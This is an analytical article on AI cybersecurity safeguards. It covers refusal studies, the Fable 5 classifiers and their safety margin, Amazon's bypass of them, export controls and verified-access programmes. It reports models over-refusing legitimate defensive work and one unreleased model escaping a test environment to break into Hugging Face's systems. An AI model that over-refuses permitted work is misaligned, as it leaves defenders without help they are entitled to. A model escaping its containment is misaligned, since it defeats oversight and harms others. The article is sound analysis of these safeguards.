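| Without security-sensitive terms | 11.2% |
| With security-sensitive terms | 30.5% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| With terms, without authorisation | 28.7% |
| With both | 50.0% |

The models refused requests with security-sensitive terms 2.72 times as often as other requests. Like the injection detectors that flag harmless security manuals, they reacted to language that defenders can hardly avoid. But judging by the percentages, only about 118 conversations contained the listed terms, so nearly nine in ten refusals involved none of them.

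Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict refusals. A classifier that used a numerical representation of each request's meaning ranked a refused request above an answered one 83% of the time. One that used only the presence of the terms or a statement of authorisation did so 57% of the time, close to chance. The researchers conclude that the models react to similarity in meaning, not to keywords. The second classifier also predicted poorly because the terms are rare. A feature present in 5% of conversations can't account for most refusals, even if it has a strong effect where it occurs.

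Requests that stated authorisation were refused more often. Students may have mentioned it mainly when a request sounded dangerous, which would explain the pattern even if the statement had no effect. When the researchers retried the same tasks without the statement, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which is better evidence that the statement itself increased refusals. However, the paper describes rewording refused requests, and if the researchers retried only those, some would probably have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The 50% in the last row is even weaker evidence, since it represents about five refusals in ten conversations.

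Campbell and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attackers, who often fake them. In the naive Bayes example, a cue that harmful senders copy often enough should count as a sign of harm. A detector that follows this rule is harder to fool with false claims, but it penalises people who tell the truth. The espionage operators' success also shows that developers can't count on models to distrust such claims.

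The models most often refused requests for work that defenders need. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attack, and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about reading logs. The study included no harmful requests, so it can't show how many attacks the same caution would have prevented.

### Strict classifiers at the launch of Fable 5

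Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with separate classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic also gave the same underlying model, without the cyber safeguards, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies as Mythos 5.

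With this fallback, a user whose request is wrongly flagged gets a worse answer rather than none. A flagged harmful request also still reaches a model, so the older model's own defences matter. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's attack tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request had to look clearly safe to get through.

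The published tests support the claim that the classifiers were hard to get past. In one test, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive tasks, although nobody tried to evade them. In more than 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty, participants found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

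Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure covers all users, most of whom don't work in security. If 4% of sessions concerned security and the classifiers interrupted every one, the overall rate could still be under 5%. One practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK mistook the figure for a false-positive rate and found that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards far more often than that.

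Complaints began within a day. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes a user who said the model rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post.

### Amazon's report and the shutdown

Two days after the launch, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials tried for hours but failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

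On 12 June the government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Nobody disputed this, but the government and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from it.

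### A dangerous gap or routine defensive work

The administration reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. According to Lawfare's summary, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, the main concern was how capable a model would be without its safeguards.

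Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the demonstration had revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. In the company's later tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had reached only into the safety margin, where requests are unlikely to be dangerous.

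Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the behaviour as ordinary defensive work and argues that no developer could remove it without making the model worse at defence.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they argued Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so.

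The letter is useful evidence of how much defenders value these models, but weaker evidence about Amazon's findings, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and her colleagues signed without seeing it. The signers had practical reasons for concern. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that Mozilla had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in a single version of Firefox.

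Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether the researchers got past a safeguard with whether they obtained anything dangerous. They did get past a safeguard in some sense, since Fable 5 first refused their request and later did related work. But Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that they obtained nothing dangerous.

That comparison doesn't settle whether the same method could have uncovered flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. The researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. If weaker models also find those flaws, they are easy to find, but the method might still work on harder ones. Anthropic says the method exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its account covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. The government published no evidence that the method could find harder ones.

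The episode also isn't evidence that correcting false alarms creates weaknesses. Amazon's researchers got past the classifiers within days of the launch, despite the large safety margin and before Anthropic had relaxed them.

### The new classifier and its false alarms

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too general to help an attacker. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

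The 99% figure measures recall on one known technique. Anthropic gave no figure for variations on Amazon's method, and a similar defence for PDFrate had worked only against the exact attack its designers expected. Anthropic warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much. This is consistent with Moussouris's prediction that blocking the behaviour would harm defensive work, though the size of the harm is unknown.

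A later benchmark gives a rough idea of how much the cyber safeguards as a whole lower performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, share the same weights but have different safeguards. According to paddo, Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to security. The figure doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier added in July.

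Shortly after the redeployment, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers should distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of physical systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
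| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, malware reverse engineering | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic says that in high-risk work, legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier given only the conversation can't check either. More training examples, including matched pairs, would not supply that information.

The line between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability finding is also hard to draw because it depends on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw, which changes as those models improve. The same request could therefore move from one category to the other over time.

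The severity scale that Anthropic drafted for jailbreaks also relies on comparison with other tools. It runs from 0 to 4, and ratings depend on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers already have is rated 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would rank at or near the bottom. The scale is a reasonable measure of immediate danger, but the government was also worried about what a failed safeguard might release next time. The scale can reflect such worries only through its measure of breadth and a provision for raising a score by judgement.

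### Fewer blocks and unknown misses

Anthropic had promised to reduce false alarms and started with biology. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, allowing the model to answer everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and to help with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, which by then was Opus 5.

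Anthropic says the retrained classifier became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. Internal and external experts had commented on its new rules. Anthropic's illustration also shows that the boundary moved, so requests that were once inside the safety margin now pass, which gives up some protection, as raising a threshold would.

Miss rates before and after the update would show how much each contributed, but Anthropic published neither. The most informative figure would be the miss rate on dangerous tasks disguised as ordinary research.

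Cybersecurity followed in November with Fable 5.2. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Pogorelec also reports Anthropic's statement that the safeguards are as robust as before, but gives no miss rate for either version.

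A drop in the number of blocked requests doesn't show whether a classifier still catches the harmful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier blocks 10,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful, and an update reduces the total to 4,000. Those 4,000 could include all 50 harmful requests or none of them, and the company would report a 60% reduction either way. Harmful requests are so rare that missing all of them would barely change the number of blocks.

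Harmless work still sets off the safeguards. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for simple security holes in his own project. It found one that he could fix with a single line, and then the cyber safeguards stopped the work. This is one person's experience, and he did not name the Claude model he was using.

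Anthropic's usage policy, in force since 12 November, expressly permits security research on systems that the user owns or operates. The case illustrates the problem of applying this rule without information about who owns the code. The policy therefore states that a block does not in itself mean the user has broken the rules.

### Verifying the person instead of the wording

Verified-access programmes try to supply the missing information. Users prove who they are and what they do, so the company no longer has to infer their authorisation from the tone or vocabulary of a request. The company then relaxes the safeguards on those accounts and can keep the classifiers strict for everyone else, which reduces the pressure to correct false alarms in ways that might let attacks through.

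Both Anthropic and OpenAI had programmes for verifying defenders by April 2026. According to the website AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI restricted its model GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The website's author had just been through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Claude had blocked the author's work in the morning, and Anthropic approved the application that afternoon.

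Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access in October. All include Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by level.

| Level | Who can apply | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with a paid plan | The only level open to independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Stricter security requirements |
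| Specialized Access | Organisations only | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |

Applicants to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program provide identity details, describe their security work and attest that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within seven business days (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), but some people wait much less. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes running into a cyber block during a programming session in September and going through verification the same day.

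Verified users also give up some privacy and convenience. By default, Anthropic retains their data and lets its staff review automated safety flags. Users with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant login and stop using API keys, the long-lived passwords that programs use to reach a model. Until then, each key expires after seven days.

Approval covers only security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A security consultancy needs separate approval for each service it provides to clients. For now, companies that want to sell a product built on the verified models can only register their interest.

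Anthropic offers more limited access to organisations that don't want or can't get verification. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks repairs. The product limits what users can do with the model, so Anthropic depends less on judging the purpose of each request.

### What verification cannot establish

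An attacker can type a false job title in seconds, but passing an identity check takes more effort and leaves a record. Verified identity is therefore closer to the hard-to-fake signals that Frankel and Kartik treat as an exception. The espionage operators' story about working for a security company would not have been enough on its own to pass such a check.

But a determined group might set up or take over a real company. Malware makers have used a similar tactic, impersonating registered businesses to obtain signing certificates. An attacker could also steal a verified account. Anthropic has login requirements to address theft, and it can narrow or withdraw access, but neither measure prevents an employee from misusing a legitimate account. Much of the checking depends on an approved organisation's administrators, who decide which people in it receive access.

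Verifying a researcher's identity also does little to establish whether a particular task is legitimate. A researcher approved to examine their employer's code may also examine a stranger's without permission, and the code may look much the same. Anthropic therefore still needs to monitor for misuse, which is its stated reason for retaining data. Some organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme without data retention, which leaves less data to examine if something goes wrong.

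The programme can also reject genuine defenders. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Individuals can't apply for the two higher levels, however skilled they are. These rules probably reduce misuse, but they make access depend partly on a person's employer and country.

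Attackers don't have to apply. Bianco (2026) points out in *The safety penalty* that they can choose models with downloadable weights and few restrictions, or strip the safety training out of others. Defenders can use such models too, and the developer in Cornelißen's account finished his security check with one, the Chinese model GLM 5.3.

In an emergency, even a short delay matters. Bianco describes an incident in July 2026 in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate, their usual cloud model refused the forensic work. They were able to switch quickly to GLM-5.2 because hosting models is their business, but the refusal still delayed their response.
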